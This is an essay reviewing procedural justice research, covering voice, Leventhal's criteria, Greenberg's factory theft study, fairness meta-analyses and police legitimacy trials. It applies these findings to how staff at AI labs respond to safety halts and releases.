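# Does fair process make AI lab safety decisions more legitimate and better followed?

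## What fair process means and why people respond to it

Procedural justice is a field of social psychology that studies how people judge the way an authority reaches a decision, rather than its outcome for them. Psychologists began studying it in legal disputes in the early 1970s, and researchers have since studied it in workplaces, police forces, tax offices and governments. Its subject is also called fair process, which refers to how well someone makes and communicates a decision, as judged by the people it affects. The field's central finding, the fair process effect, is that people respond better to a decision, especially an unwelcome one, when they think the process was fair.

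AI labs are the companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. Some of their decisions will be unwelcome to somebody. A restrictive decision holds back training, release or access on safety grounds, as when OpenAI paused training in 2026. A permissive decision goes ahead over safety objections, as when a lab releases a model that some of its own staff think is unsafe to release. A lab's safety framework is its written rules on which capabilities or test results require stronger safeguards, a delay or a halt. Someone still has to judge whether a particular model meets those criteria, and staff and management can disagree about that.

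Different people lose in the two cases. When a lab halts a run, the researchers who built the model lose months of work, employees who hold shares lose if a rival gets ahead, and customers wait. When a lab releases a model over objections, the objectors keep their pay but have lost an argument about danger, and people outside the company bear a risk nobody consulted them about. Some objectors will hold their view as a moral conviction, meaning they see it as a matter of right and wrong rather than preference or convention. A few may turn to whistleblowing, or reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act, inside or outside the organisation. The practical question is whether a fairer process would change what any of these people think or do about the decision.

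### Control, criteria and treatment

The social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began with disputes in which a third party, such as a judge, has the last word. They divided a procedure into two stages, each with its own kind of control: process control is the power to present evidence and arguments, and decision control is the power to settle the result. In *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, a review of the legal research, MacCoun (2005) sorts familiar procedures by how much of each kind the parties keep. Two parties who bargain keep both. In mediation, they give up some process control but keep decision control. In an idealised adversarial trial, they give up decision control but keep process control, and in an inquisitorial procedure they give up both.

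Thibaut and Walker described procedures for settling disputes to American students, leaving out words like "lawyer" and "judge", and a strong majority chose the adversarial procedure as the fairest. *Procedural Justice*, a 2015 review of the workplace research by Bobocel and Gosse, reports that people in Thibaut and Walker's simulated disputes rated a procedure as fairer when they could present their own evidence, even though a third party still made the decision. The psychologist Robert Folger extended this idea of process control from courtrooms to the distribution of rewards and called it "voice", which became the standard term. Voice is the chance to state one's case to the decision-maker, whether or not it changes the decision.

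Most of a lab's staff have no decision control over a halt or a release, so voice is much of what a fairer process could offer them. Voice may not be enough for researchers whom rival companies would readily hire. They have strong bargaining power, and MacCoun notes that people with such power often prefer to keep control of the decision.

Gerald Leventhal, another social psychologist, studied how pay and other resources are allocated before he turned to procedure. In 1980 he proposed six criteria people might use to judge whether a procedure is fair. The right-hand column applies them to a halt in training.

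| Criterion | Meaning | A halt that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same rules across people and over time | The lab would have stopped a more profitable project on the same test result |
| Bias suppression | No self-interest or fixed preconceptions in the decision-maker | The people who decide have no stake in a competing project |
| Accuracy | As much good information and informed opinion as possible | Evaluators have rerun the test and ruled out a faulty measurement |
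| Correctability | A way to change or reverse a wrong decision | The project team can appeal with new evidence |
| Representativeness | Attention to the concerns of every group the decision affects | Research, product and safety staff have all had a hearing |
| Ethicality | A fit with the moral values that the person holds | Managers did not mislead the team while they gathered the evidence |

Leventhal's list was largely speculative, but later research has supported much of it. When Jerald Greenberg asked managers what made their own performance reviews fair or unfair, they named consistent standards and the chance to appeal, and added two-way communication. According to Bobocel and Gosse, however, the vast majority of experiments vary voice and not Leventhal's other criteria, so most of the experimental evidence for fair process is evidence for voice.

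In 1986 Robert Bies and Joseph Moag added another element, the conduct of the people who carry out a procedure. They drew four standards from business students' accounts of looking for jobs: truthfulness, respect, proper questions and justification. Later researchers reduced these to two, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996) describe in *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* as whether decision-makers explain their reasons clearly and adequately, and whether they treat people with dignity and respect. Researchers also call explanation informational justice, which covers whether people get honest, adequate and timely reasons for a decision.

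Bies and Debra Shapiro directly tested the effect of explanations. They gave business students several cases of a manager's questionable conduct, and half the students also read an excuse for it. Those who read the excuse thought the manager was fairer and endorsed him more strongly. In a second study, students recalled a time when a boss had refused them something. Those who rated the boss's explanation as more adequate reported less anger and resentment. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because people who are no longer angry may remember the explanation more favorably.

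Scholars argued for years over whether treatment and explanation belong to procedural justice or form a separate kind of fairness. People mostly learn about a procedure by seeing someone carry it out, so in practice the two are hard to pull apart, and fair process in the broad sense takes in both. The usual contrast is with outcome favourability, which is how far a decision gives a person what they wanted. (The two interact: across 45 samples Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that process matters most when the outcome is bad.)

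### Acceptance, compliance and two kinds of legitimacy

"Responding better" to a decision can mean several things. Acceptance is willingness to live with the decision, usually measured by what people say. Compliance is doing what the decision requires, measured by how people act. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that an authority is entitled to decide and that they should obey it. Normative legitimacy is whether the authority is entitled to decide, whatever people believe.

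Suppose a lab's chief executive halts a training run after hearing from the project team, and gives full reasons. Nearly everyone comes away believing she had the authority to do so, but the lab's own rules give that power to a safety committee, which never met. She has perceived legitimacy but, at least by the lab's rules, no normative legitimacy. One researcher says he can live with the halt but continues the experiment on a spare machine, so he accepts the decision without complying with it. Another thinks the halt is absurd and tells everyone so, but stops work because the company has revoked her access, which is compliance without acceptance.

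Survey data also show a gap between what people say and what they do. The psychologist Tom Tyler and Yuen Huo surveyed Californians about their encounters with legal authorities. MacCoun reports their results as standardised path coefficients, which measure the strength of a statistical link (0 means none). Acceptance of the outcome had a link of 0.46 with the authority's perceived trustworthiness, 0.32 with fair treatment and only 0.09 with the fairness of the outcome. For compliance, the three figures were 0.12, 0.06 and 0.07. Tyler and Huo's explanation is that fear of force or punishment can make people comply whatever they think of the authority. A lab can also compel its staff, though more mildly, by shutting a team out of its computers. Whether staff stop a run on command is therefore a poor test of fair process. Careful work, candour about problems and staying in the job would be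 better tests, because managers cannot easily compel them.

When people are free to refuse a decision, their choice does seem to be related to how they judge the process. Lind and colleagues pooled data from civil litigants in nine American states whose cases had gone to compulsory but non-binding arbitration, where either side could reject the award and insist on a trial. Litigants' decisions to accept the award were more strongly linked to their judgement of the procedure (0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20).

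New Jersey had a similar scheme in the 1980s for car-accident claims of up to $15,000, which officials hoped would relieve the courts. Few such cases had ever reached trial, and most had ended in a private settlement. Under the scheme, private settlements fell from 92% to 45% because so many litigants chose a hearing instead, and cases took longer. When researchers surveyed the litigants, both plaintiffs and defendants rated the wish to "tell my side of the story" above winning or keeping costs down. Their lawyers also gave more weight to the quality of treatment than to the money. This is weak evidence that these findings may apply to experts, although MacCoun cites a study of tax audits in which professional representatives cared more about the outcome than the taxpayers did.

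Researchers disagree about the role of perceived legitimacy. Tyler has long argued that fair process raises perceived legitimacy, which then raises acceptance. James Gibson thought the causation ran the other way. In a 1987 national survey of Americans, he found a correlation of 0.42 between procedural fairness and legitimacy and 0.15 between legitimacy and acceptance, but an insignificant 0.05 between procedural fairness and acceptance. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied that a causal chain like Tyler's would produce a correlation this small, because the indirect effect is the product of the two links (0.42 × 0.15 ≈ 0.06).

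The arithmetic is right, but the product would be the same if legitimacy were a common cause, with people who already respect an authority both calling its procedures fair and following its policies. MacCoun thinks that Tyler's later evidence supports him and that causation almost surely runs in both directions. If so, when a lab's staff rate its decision process highly, their ratings may partly reflect trust they already had.

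None of this bears on normative legitimacy. Tyler says his model does not address whether people ought to defer to legal authorities, and a survey could not answer that question.

### Voice without influence

In 1990 Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether people value voice only because it gives them a chance to change the result. They enrolled students in a simulated job in which the experimenter set the workload, and randomly assigned them to one of three conditions, which MacCoun describes.

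- Students without voice had no opportunity to tell the experimenter what a reasonable goal would be.
- Students with voice before the decision heard a tentative and demanding work schedule and gave their views on it. The experimenter then announced a final schedule closer to what they had said.
- Students with voice after the decision heard that the schedule was final and would not change, but that the experimenter would welcome their comments. He listened, and then repeated the original decision in "a calm and reassuring tone".

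The researchers measured how fair the students thought the procedure was and how much control they felt they had. Voice before the decision produced higher fairness ratings than voice after it, and both produced significantly higher ratings of fairness and control than no voice.

Students who spoke before the decision also got a schedule closer to what they wanted, so their ratings reflect both the hearing and the better result. Neither the students who spoke too late nor those who never spoke could affect the workload. The late speakers still judged the procedure fairer than those who never spoke, even though the experimenter had told them they could not change the outcome. Lind and his colleagues concluded that a chance to state one's opinion raises fairness judgements "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision".

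People may respond this way because they value a hearing for its own sake, perhaps as a sign of respect. But the late speakers also felt more control than the silent students, although they had none, so they may have judged the process fairer partly because they mistakenly thought they had influence. Lind and his colleagues raised this possibility. Earlier correlational work by Earley and Lind had suggested that perceived control does not explain the effect of voice, which favours the first explanation without ruling out the second. The stakes were also small, since a student who accepts a heavy schedule in a simulation gives up much less than a researcher whose project the company cancels.

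### Three explanations and what they predict

The oldest explanation, held by Thibaut and Walker and by Leventhal, is that people want fair procedures because fair procedures lead to better outcomes for them. If that were the whole explanation, voice would matter only to the extent that it could change the decision, and speaking after the decision would have no effect. The 1990 experiment counts against this, because speaking after the decision still helped. But speaking beforehand helped more, which is consistent with outcomes being part of the explanation.

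*Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) reports that having a say in a decision makes people think they will get what they want. If that holds in an AI lab, consulting staff before a release raises the hopes of those who oppose it, and some of them will be more disappointed if the release goes ahead.

Lind and Tyler proposed a different account in 1988, the group-value model. Under this model, people care about their standing in the groups they belong to, and they infer it from how the group's authorities treat them. The most important factors are whether the procedure is neutral, whether the authority means well, and whether it recognises the person's standing, largely through courtesy and respect for rights. A respectful hearing should therefore help even when it cannot change the result. Process should also affect loyalty to an institution more than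 it affects satisfaction with any single decision, and it should have the most effect on people who identify with the group.

Some evidence supports the last of these predictions. Huo and colleagues surveyed union members of varying ethnicity about conflicts with their supervisors. Members who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept the supervisor's decision, but this did not hold for those who identified strongly with a minority group and weakly with American society. In other studies, of workers in the United States and English teachers in Japan, fair treatment mattered more in conflicts within a group, and a favourable outcome mattered more in conflicts between groups. A lab employee who identifies with the company should then respond more to fair process than a colleague whose first loyalty is to the wider field of AI safety. The public is outside the company,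 so on this account fair treatment within the lab should have little effect on public attitudes.

The remaining explanation, fairness heuristic theory, comes from Lind and Kees van den Bos. People under an authority have to let it make decisions that could hurt them, usually without knowing its motives. The theory holds that they judge those motives by the fairness of the process or the outcome, and can use either when they lack information about the other. Process should therefore matter less when people have better information. In laboratory experiments, voice did have less effect when participants already knew whether the authority was trustworthy, knew what others had received, or learned the outcome before the process. The effect seldom disappeared, and MacCoun points out that nobody knows how often these conditions occur outside the laboratory.

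This account suggests that fair process could affect how staff at AI labs judge safety decisions, but that its effect may be limited. If a lab halts a run, nobody sees the accident that the halt may have prevented. Whether the decision was right can stay uncertain for years, and in the meantime staff have little except the process to judge it by. But employees who made up their minds about the leadership long ago should be hard to sway with one more meeting, and those who learn of a cancellation before they hear how it was decided have already begun to judge it by its outcome.

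These explanations are compatible. Lind and Tyler thought that self-interest and standing both matter, and which matters more may depend on when people are asked. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that before people knew the outcome, they preferred the procedure they expected to give them the best result, but afterwards they judged it by how they had been treated. If a lab asks its staff in advance how it should make release decisions, they will probably talk a lot about control, but they may later judge the lab by how courteously it treated them and how well it explained its decisions.

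### When voice pacifies and when it backfires

If people feel better after a hearing that changes nothing, someone can use hearings to keep them quiet. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a "double-edged sword" for this reason. He describes a settlement conference in an injury case where the lawyers had agreed on terms without their clients. The plaintiff's lawyer warned that his client might refuse because she was set on a hearing before a judge. So the judge put on his robe and staged one in a courtroom with no spectators. She told her story from the witness stand and then agreed to the settlement. An insurance executive also once asked MacCoun and a colleague how to make meetings with claims adjusters more formal so that fewer customers would contest their claims.

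Ronald Cohen had already raised this worry in 1985, arguing that employers and employees have conflicting interests and that employers can use limited participation to win loyalty. Other critics borrowed the Marxist term "false consciousness" for the idea that institutions keep people from seeing their real interests. MacCoun is uneasy about scholars telling ordinary people that they have misunderstood their own lives, but he thinks the danger is real and that the field says too little about it. Lind and his colleagues drew a similar lesson from their own experiment. Voice raised fairness ratings even when the experimenter openly said that it would change nothing, so they reasoned that it should raise them even more when a decision-maker hides this.

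This objection is to using the fair process effect, and it doesn't dispute that the effect exists. It applies to both restrictive and permissive decisions. A lab that has already fixed a release date can still hold a listening session for its safety team, and the members may leave calmer even though the model is no safer. High acceptance among staff is therefore weak evidence that a decision was sound, or that anyone weighed their objections. MacCoun proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. A lab could count how many objections in a year changed a safeguard, a date or a decision, and compare that number with the objectors' estimates.

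Managers who rely on empty hearings also run a risk. Folger, who introduced the term "voice", described an opposite result called the frustration effect. People who have voice and find that it never matters can end up more dissatisfied than people who had none, because they expected something to come of speaking. Other people's opinions can make this worse. Folger and his colleagues found that what others thought of an allocation influenced how fair its recipients judged it, so a person who suspects that the hearing was a sham, and whose colleagues agree, has little reason left to give the decision-maker the benefit of the doubt.

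The students in the 1990 study were unlikely to feel any of this, because they faced a single decision and the experimenter told them honestly that it was final. A safety team deals with the same managers release after release, and its members talk to each other. If management invites objections every time and every release goes ahead unchanged, the team has the kind of experience Folger's frustration effect describes, and its members may stop objecting inside the company or take their objections elsewhere.

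## Pay cuts and dismissals: explanations, theft and lawsuits

Pay cuts and dismissals are good cases for testing whether fair process changes what people do as well as what they say. Employees who lose wages or a job lose much more than students do when an experimenter in a laboratory ignores their views on a workload, and some employees retaliate by stealing, resigning or suing.

### Two speeches about one pay cut

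The best-known evidence comes from *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (Greenberg, 1990), which followed three factories in the American Midwest for 30 weeks. The factories made small mechanical parts, mostly for the aerospace and car industries. After losing two large contracts, their owner cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of the plants instead of laying anyone off. The third plant did not depend on those contracts, so its workers kept their full pay and served as a comparison. The workers had no union. On average they were in their late twenties, with about 11 years of schooling and three years at the company.

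The workers had no say in the cut, and Greenberg chose at random how each of the two plants would hear about it. At one, the company president held a meeting that lasted about 90 minutes. The president said that everyone would take the same cut, from the top down, and that it would avoid layoffs. The president then used charts of the company's cash flow to explain why the trouble was temporary. About an hour of questions followed, and each answer included an expression of regret. At the other plant, a vice-president spoke for about 15 minutes, didn't apologize, and took one or two questions before leaving to catch a plane.

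Both workforces learned that lost contracts had caused the cut and that it should last ten weeks, so the study compares a full, apologetic explanation with a curt one. To check that the explanations differed in this way, Greenberg played recordings of the meetings to 112 students, and nearly all agreed that the president had given more information and shown more remorse.

Head office staff, who did not know what Greenberg expected to find, took inventory every week outside working hours. They measured theft as the percentage of tools, supplies and other stock not accounted for by known waste, sales, use or depreciation.

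| | Full explanation | Curt explanation | No pay cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock missing during the cut | 5.7% | 8.9% | 3.7% |
| Resignations during the cut | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Workers' rating of how fair their pay was, before the cut | 61.2 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| The same rating during the cut | 59.6 | 40.2 | 61.0 |
| The same rating after the cut | 56.0 | 57.4 | 58.0 |

Theft differed significantly among all three plants during the pay cut, but not before or after it. Theft at the comparison plant did not change significantly over the 30 weeks, so its 3.7% is a rough guide to the normal level. Compared with that level, theft rose by 5.2 percentage points after the curt explanation and by 2.0 after the full one, a rise about 60% smaller. At the plant that received the curt explanation, 12 of the 52 people still working there resigned during the ten weeks of the cut.

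At the president's plant, workers rated their pay as about as fair during the cut as before it, yet theft there still rose significantly. A manager who looked only at the questionnaires would have concluded that the speech had solved the problem. The ratings come only from workers who stayed and filled in every form, while the stock count covers the whole plant. At the plant given the curt explanation, the ratings cover only 30 of the original 53 workers. Those who resigned were probably among the angriest, so the fall in the ratings there may understate how unfair workers thought their pay was.

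### What two plants can prove

Greenberg randomly chose which factory heard which speech, but with only two factories, this could not even out existing differences between them. Greenberg acknowledged that one factory might already have had looser norms about stealing, or a workforce less inclined to believe that the cut would end. The statistical tests treat each plant's ten weekly theft figures as the data, so they can show that theft really was higher at one plant than at the other in those weeks, but not that the speech was the reason. Testing that properly would take many plants with each kind of speech.

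The speeches also differed in the amount of information and remorse, the time for questions and the speaker's rank, and any of these differences could have caused the effect. Greenberg also could not tell whether workers stole to make up their lost pay or to hurt the company, or whether the workers who stole were the ones who resigned.

*Correlates of Employee Theft* surveyed employees at 18 fast-food restaurants where theft was a problem. It covered more workplaces but could only show correlations. Employees' ratings of how fair the procedures were helped explain how much theft they saw around them, but their ratings of personal treatment and of the fairness of outcomes did not. The result for procedures supports the general claim that unfair process is associated with theft. The result for personal treatment fits poorly with Greenberg's findings, because his speeches differed mainly in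 treatment and explanation, not in the procedure behind the pay cut.

The factory study is still good evidence because it recorded what workers did after a real pay cut, and the pattern is large and appears in both theft and resignations. It is less certain how far the study applies to an AI lab. A researcher whose project the lab halts usually loses no wages, so they are unlikely to steal as compensation, but they may well feel resentment or resign. The president could also promise that pay would return after ten weeks, which workers could check, whereas a lab that halts a training run often cannot say when it will resume.

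### Who sues after losing a job

Ten years later Greenberg studied dismissals with Allan Lind, who had run the 1990 experiment on voice. In *The winding road from employee to complainant*, Lind, Greenberg and colleagues (2000) interviewed 996 people who had recently been fired or laid off, to learn who thought about claiming wrongful termination and who went on to file a claim. A National Science Foundation grant summary for what appears to be the same project describes recruiting people at state unemployment offices and asking how they were treated before the dismissal, whether they had money troubles, whether they knew how to make a claim and whether they felt discriminated against.

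The measure of treatment was workers' own reports of how their employer had treated them when it let them go. This was one of the two strongest correlates of claiming, along with how much people expected to win. The second correlate suggests that courtesy alone doesn't keep employers out of court.

Someone already planning to sue has reason to remember the last meeting as harsh. To address this, Lind and colleagues interviewed 163 of the workers again four months later and fitted statistical models to both rounds of answers. They concluded that how people felt they were treated affected whether they filed claims, and not the reverse. Two rounds of interviews give stronger evidence than a single survey, but this design can't establish causation. The second round covered about one worker in six, and only some of those will have filed a claim. Even the first interview took place after the dismissal,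 when people had already begun to explain it to themselves.

Two rounds of interviews also cannot rule out a common cause. An employer that dismisses someone illegally may well be rude too. If the former employee then reports bad treatment and files a claim, the reason for the claim may be the illegality, in which case kinder treatment would not have prevented it. Separating the effect of rudeness from that of illegality would take an independent judgement of each case's merits, or an experiment in which employers varied how they dismissed people.

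When an AI lab dismisses researchers, as OpenAI has done, they may later complain publicly that they were treated unfairly. That belief could be a reason for the complaint, a result of the dispute, or simply accurate.

### Why process matters most to the losers

Process may look so important in these studies because pay cuts and dismissals are both bad outcomes. Brockner and Wiesenfeld found that process affects people's reactions more when the outcome is bad, which statisticians call an interaction between process and outcome. They found this pattern in reactions to layoffs, relocations, pay freezes, a smoking ban and a drug-testing policy, and in samples from Germany, Hong Kong and the Netherlands as well as the United States.

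Suppose a lab reviews its research projects and a month later asks the staff on each project to rate their commitment to the lab out of 100. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Average commitment (invented) | Unfair process | Fair process | Effect of process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project continues | 74 | 80 | 80 − 74 = 6 |
| Project cancelled | 35 | 62 | 62 − 35 = 27 |
| Effect of the outcome | 74 − 35 = 39 | 80 − 62 = 18 | |

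Fair process adds 6 points among people who kept their projects and 27 among those who lost them. The interaction is the difference between those effects, 27 − 6 = 21. Losing a project lowers the score by 39 points after an unfair process and by 18 after a fair one, also a difference of 21. So "process matters more when the outcome is bad" and "the outcome matters more when the process is unfair" describe the same interaction. The score is lowest among people who lost their projects after an unfair process.

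An average can hide this. If the lab cancels one project in ten, and process is equally fair for winners and losers, the average effect of process across the staff is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 27 = 8.1 points. A manager who saw that average in a staff survey might decide that fair process hardly matters, although its effect is 27 points for people whose projects the lab cancelled. Fair process does not make up for the loss either, since people in this example who lost their project fairly still score 12 points below those who kept theirs unfairly.

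Greenberg's factory study could not show this interaction because nobody in it kept full pay and got a curt explanation. A laboratory experiment that Greenberg published in 1993, which Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe, included people who were paid fairly but subjected to an unfair procedure. Participants did a clerical task for fair or unfair pay. The experimenter also varied whether the method of scoring their work was valid and how considerately they were treated. People stole the most money when unfair pay came with an unfair procedure, whether the unfairness was in the scoring or in how they were treated. The sums were small, but the design avoids the factory study's main weakness.

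Brockner and Wiesenfeld chose not to calculate an average size for the interaction because the studies measured such different things, from theft to trust in management. Their review is good evidence of the effect's direction but provides little evidence of its size. Brockner and Bobocel (2024) still list unwanted outcomes, uncertainty and conflict over scarce resources among the conditions in which fair treatment matters most. A lab deciding which projects get computing power could easily meet all three.

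One explanation for the interaction is that people look for someone to blame when something bad happens to them, and an unfair procedure gives them a reason to blame whoever ran it. People with a good outcome have less reason to look for a culprit, so the procedure matters less to them. Brockner, Fishman and colleagues tested this explanation in three studies in *Procedural Fairness, Outcome Favorability, and Judgments of an Authority's Responsibility*. In two of them, how responsible employees held the authority helped explain the link between fair procedure and their reaction to a bad outcome.

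This research applies better to decisions that restrict work than to decisions that allow it. Brockner and Wiesenfeld judge an outcome by whether it is fair and whether it benefits the person materially. By that standard, a team whose project the lab cancels has clearly had a bad outcome. A safety researcher who objects to a release and is overruled keeps the same salary and may gain if the company's shares rise. The researcher may still think the outcome is terrible, but most of this evidence concerns people who personally lost something, such as wages, a job or an arbitration case.

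### Attitudes and behaviour in the meta-analyses

*Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) is a meta-analysis that averages the results of 183 studies of fairness at work. *Justice at the Millennium, a Decade Later* (Colquitt, Scott and colleagues, 2013) does the same with 493 samples. The table gives each measure's average correlation with fair procedure, where 0 means no link and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

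| What researchers measured | 2001 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.52 | 0.56 (in the supervisor), 0.54 (in the organisation) |
| Helpful conduct beyond the job's duties | 0.23 (towards the organisation), 0.19 (towards individuals) | 0.23 |
| Performance of the job itself | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Harmful conduct such as theft and retaliation | −0.27 | −0.23 |

Employees' views of how fair procedures are have correlations of about 0.5 with their attitudes and about 0.2 with their behaviour. The gap is larger than it looks, because the share of variation two measures have in common is the square of their correlation. That share is 25% at a correlation of 0.50 and less than 4% at 0.19. Someone who knew how fair each employee thought the procedures were could make a decent guess at who trusted the company, but a poor one at who did good work.

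Part of the gap probably arises because the same employee often rates both the company's fairness and their own trust in it on one questionnaire. Somebody having a bad week will mark both down, which produces a correlation even if neither affects the other. Colquitt and colleagues warned in 2001 that this could have inflated many of their figures. Job performance is less prone to this problem because the rating often comes from a supervisor. Nobody can tell from these averages how much of the 0.5 is real, so the figures for behaviour are a safer guide to what a fairer process might achieve. But those figures are also correlations, and they may arise because good employees get better treatment.

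The averages also suggest that some parts of fair process matter more than others. In the 2001 analysis, ratings of a procedure's fairness were more closely related to Leventhal's criteria, such as consistency and lack of bias (0.53), than to voice (0.41). When the perceived fairness of the outcome was held constant, the criteria still made a clear difference and voice added almost nothing. Voice was also only weakly related to job performance (0.14, with a margin of error that included zero). Since most experiments on fair process vary voice, they may have concentrated on one of the weaker parts of fair process. A lab that wants its staff to see a halt as fair might do better to apply the same test to every project than to hold another consultation.

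Colquitt and colleagues found in 2001 that withdrawal from work (absence, neglect, quitting and intending to quit) had a correlation of −0.36 with fair procedure. When they put all the kinds of fairness into one model, the fairness of the outcome had by far the strongest link with withdrawal (−0.51), followed by explanation (−0.21) and procedure (−0.10). The kinds of fairness overlap so much that the exact figures are unreliable, but their order suggests that consulting staff may not be enough for a lab to keep them. In Greenberg's factories, where both workforces took the same cut, a poor explanation seemed to drive many people out, but across workplaces in general, the decision itself seems to matter more than how it is made or explained.

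Fairness may also affect theft and sabotage for different reasons than it affects effort. In the 2013 analysis, Colquitt and colleagues could partly explain fairness's links with good work and helpfulness through trust, commitment and similar signs of a sound working relationship. Harmful conduct did not fit that explanation, and people's positive and negative feelings explained it better. If feelings matter more for harmful conduct, an employee who is angry about one decision might do damage even in a company they generally trust.

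### When a fair process hurts the loser

People can blame an unfair process for a bad outcome. A candidate rejected after a careless interview, for example, can blame the interviewer. If the interview was thorough, the standards clear and the explanation honest, the obvious conclusion is that another candidate was better. A fair process may therefore leave the rejected candidate less angry with the employer but with a lower opinion of themselves.

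The main exception in the evidence that Brockner and Wiesenfeld collected was a few results that ran opposite to the usual interaction. These tended to come from studies that asked people to evaluate themselves instead of the decision or the organisation. In *Towards a "Fairer" Conception of Process Fairness*, Brockner, Wiesenfeld and Diekmann later argued that people's usual preference for a fairer process can weaken, disappear or reverse when the process stops them from meeting a basic need, such as feeling good about themselves or keeping a sense of control.

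In an AI lab, this should matter most when a decision depends on how good someone's work was. If a lab halts a run because it lost outside contracts, as Greenberg's factories did, the team can see from a full explanation that it did nothing wrong. But if careful tests showed that the team's safeguards had failed, its members learn from an equally full explanation that their work was not good enough. They may accept the decision and still lose confidence in themselves, which a survey would miss if it covered only trust in management.

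A safety researcher is in a similar position when the lab hears their objection in full and then rejects it. The researcher can no longer blame the rejection on not being heard. The remaining explanations are that the argument was weak or that the leadership weighs the danger differently. The first is hard on the researcher, and the second may be a better reason to leave than a badly run meeting would have been.

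Managers can find fair process burdensome too. According to Brockner and colleagues, it can frustrate the needs of people who act fairly as well as those who receive fair treatment. The vice-president in Greenberg's study had a plane to catch, whereas the president spent an hour apologising to workers about their wages.

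## Police encounters: whether fair treatment changes behaviour

Greenberg's study had only two factories, too few to separate the effect of a speech from other differences between the factories. Police researchers have run larger experiments, changing how officers treated people in dozens of randomly chosen places. Most of these experiments test a theory that Tyler based on a survey of Chicago residents in the 1980s.

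### Tyler's chain from treatment to obedience

In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler argued against the common view that people obey because it serves their interests. According to Hamilton's (1991) review of the book in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 Chicago residents in the spring of 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. To study the effect of personal experience, Tyler used only people who had dealt with the police or courts over something in which they had a stake, 652 in the first round and 291 in the second.

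Tyler compared people's views of legitimacy and morality with their judgements of risk, and reports in *Obeying the Law in America* that both legitimacy and morality influenced everyday compliance. He concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals. Legitimacy in turn depended heavily on whether people thought the authorities followed fair procedures. Applied to the police, the theory makes three separate claims:

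- When officers treat people more fairly, those people judge the police to be fairer.
- People who judge the police to be fairer come to see them as more legitimate.
- People who see the police as more legitimate are more likely to obey the law.

To use this chain, a police chief also has to get officers to behave differently, which turned out to be a separate problem.

Tyler interviewed people twice, so he could look at how their views changed after an encounter. But Hamilton warned that his statistical models "are theories, not facts", because other models might fit the same answers equally well. She thought the analyses of change over time most needed replication, because they were the most complex and had the smallest samples. The evidence on compliance was also self-reported, in telephone interviews.

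Hamilton also doubted that good procedure could make up for a bad enough outcome. Revolutionary leaders tend to talk about who gets what, not about procedure, and she suspected that the freedom to complain would not satisfy people who are short of food for long.

### Breath tests in Queensland

The first randomised field trial of the theory took place at roadside breath tests in Queensland, Australia. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues randomly assigned 60 police operations to either the usual procedure or a fairer one (*Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, 2012).

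In the usual stop, an officer told the driver how to blow into the breathalyser and said little else. These stops took about 20 seconds on average, according to Mazerolle, Antrobus and colleagues in *Shaping Citizen Perceptions of Police Legitimacy*. In the fairer version, officers followed a script. They explained the operation, said how many people die on the roads, invited questions, handed over a community newsletter and thanked the driver for something like wearing a seat belt.

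In the trial, officers gave more than 20,000 drivers a questionnaire to post back, and about 13% returned it. Drivers who had the fairer stop were 1.24 times as likely to report that their views on drinking and driving had changed. Their satisfaction with the police was 0.18 standard deviations higher, and their reported compliance was 0.07 higher. A standard deviation measures how widely answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 moderate. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.07 means a random driver from the fairer stops would report more compliance than a random driver from the usual stops about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

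Fairer treatment improved attitudes, which supports the first part of Tyler's chain, but the evidence on behaviour is much weaker. The drivers rated their own compliance, and nobody checked whether they drove drunk less often afterwards. For most of them, the only unwelcome outcome was a short delay, whereas the fair process effect should be strongest when people receive bad news.

### The Scottish replication

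MacQueen and Bradford (2015, *Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters*) tried to repeat the Queensland trial during a Christmas road-safety campaign in 2013–14. They sorted Scotland's 20 road-policing units into ten similar pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair for the new treatment. Every unit worked as usual for the first week. After a break, officers in the chosen units were supposed to cover a list of points at each stop, such as introducing themselves, giving a specific reason for the stop and asking whether the driver had any questions. They also gave out a leaflet explaining the campaign.

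Officers handed out 12,431 questionnaires, and drivers returned 816 of them (6.6%). MacQueen and Bradford built each score from several questions, and the table shows how the average scores changed after the first week.

| Drivers' views | Change in usual units | Change in units with the new treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the officers at the stop | +0.14 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
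| Trust in those officers | +0.13 | −0.02 | −0.15 |
| Satisfaction with the stop | +0.12 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| Duty to obey the police | +0.01 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Belief that the police share their values | +0.06 | −0.04 | −0.10 |

Every difference is negative, the opposite of what the researchers expected. But only the differences in fairness and satisfaction are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Ratings barely changed in the units with the new treatment. The gap arose mostly because ratings improved in the other units, two of which supplied 39% of all replies.

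MacQueen and Bradford concluded with "some certainty" that something in the new treatment had kept ratings down. That claim seems too strong for a trial with ten pairs of units and so few replies. The safer conclusion is that the benefit seen in Queensland did not reappear. The trial provides no evidence about behaviour, because the researchers measured only what drivers thought.

### How the order reached the officers

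One likely reason for the failure is that Scottish officers were already doing much of what the researchers wanted. They explained stops, reassured nervous drivers and tried to build rapport, and 86% of drivers who answered said the officers had been completely fair. In Queensland, the usual stop involved almost no conversation, so the script had much more room to improve it. The extra points may also have made the Scottish stops longer, which drivers tend to dislike.

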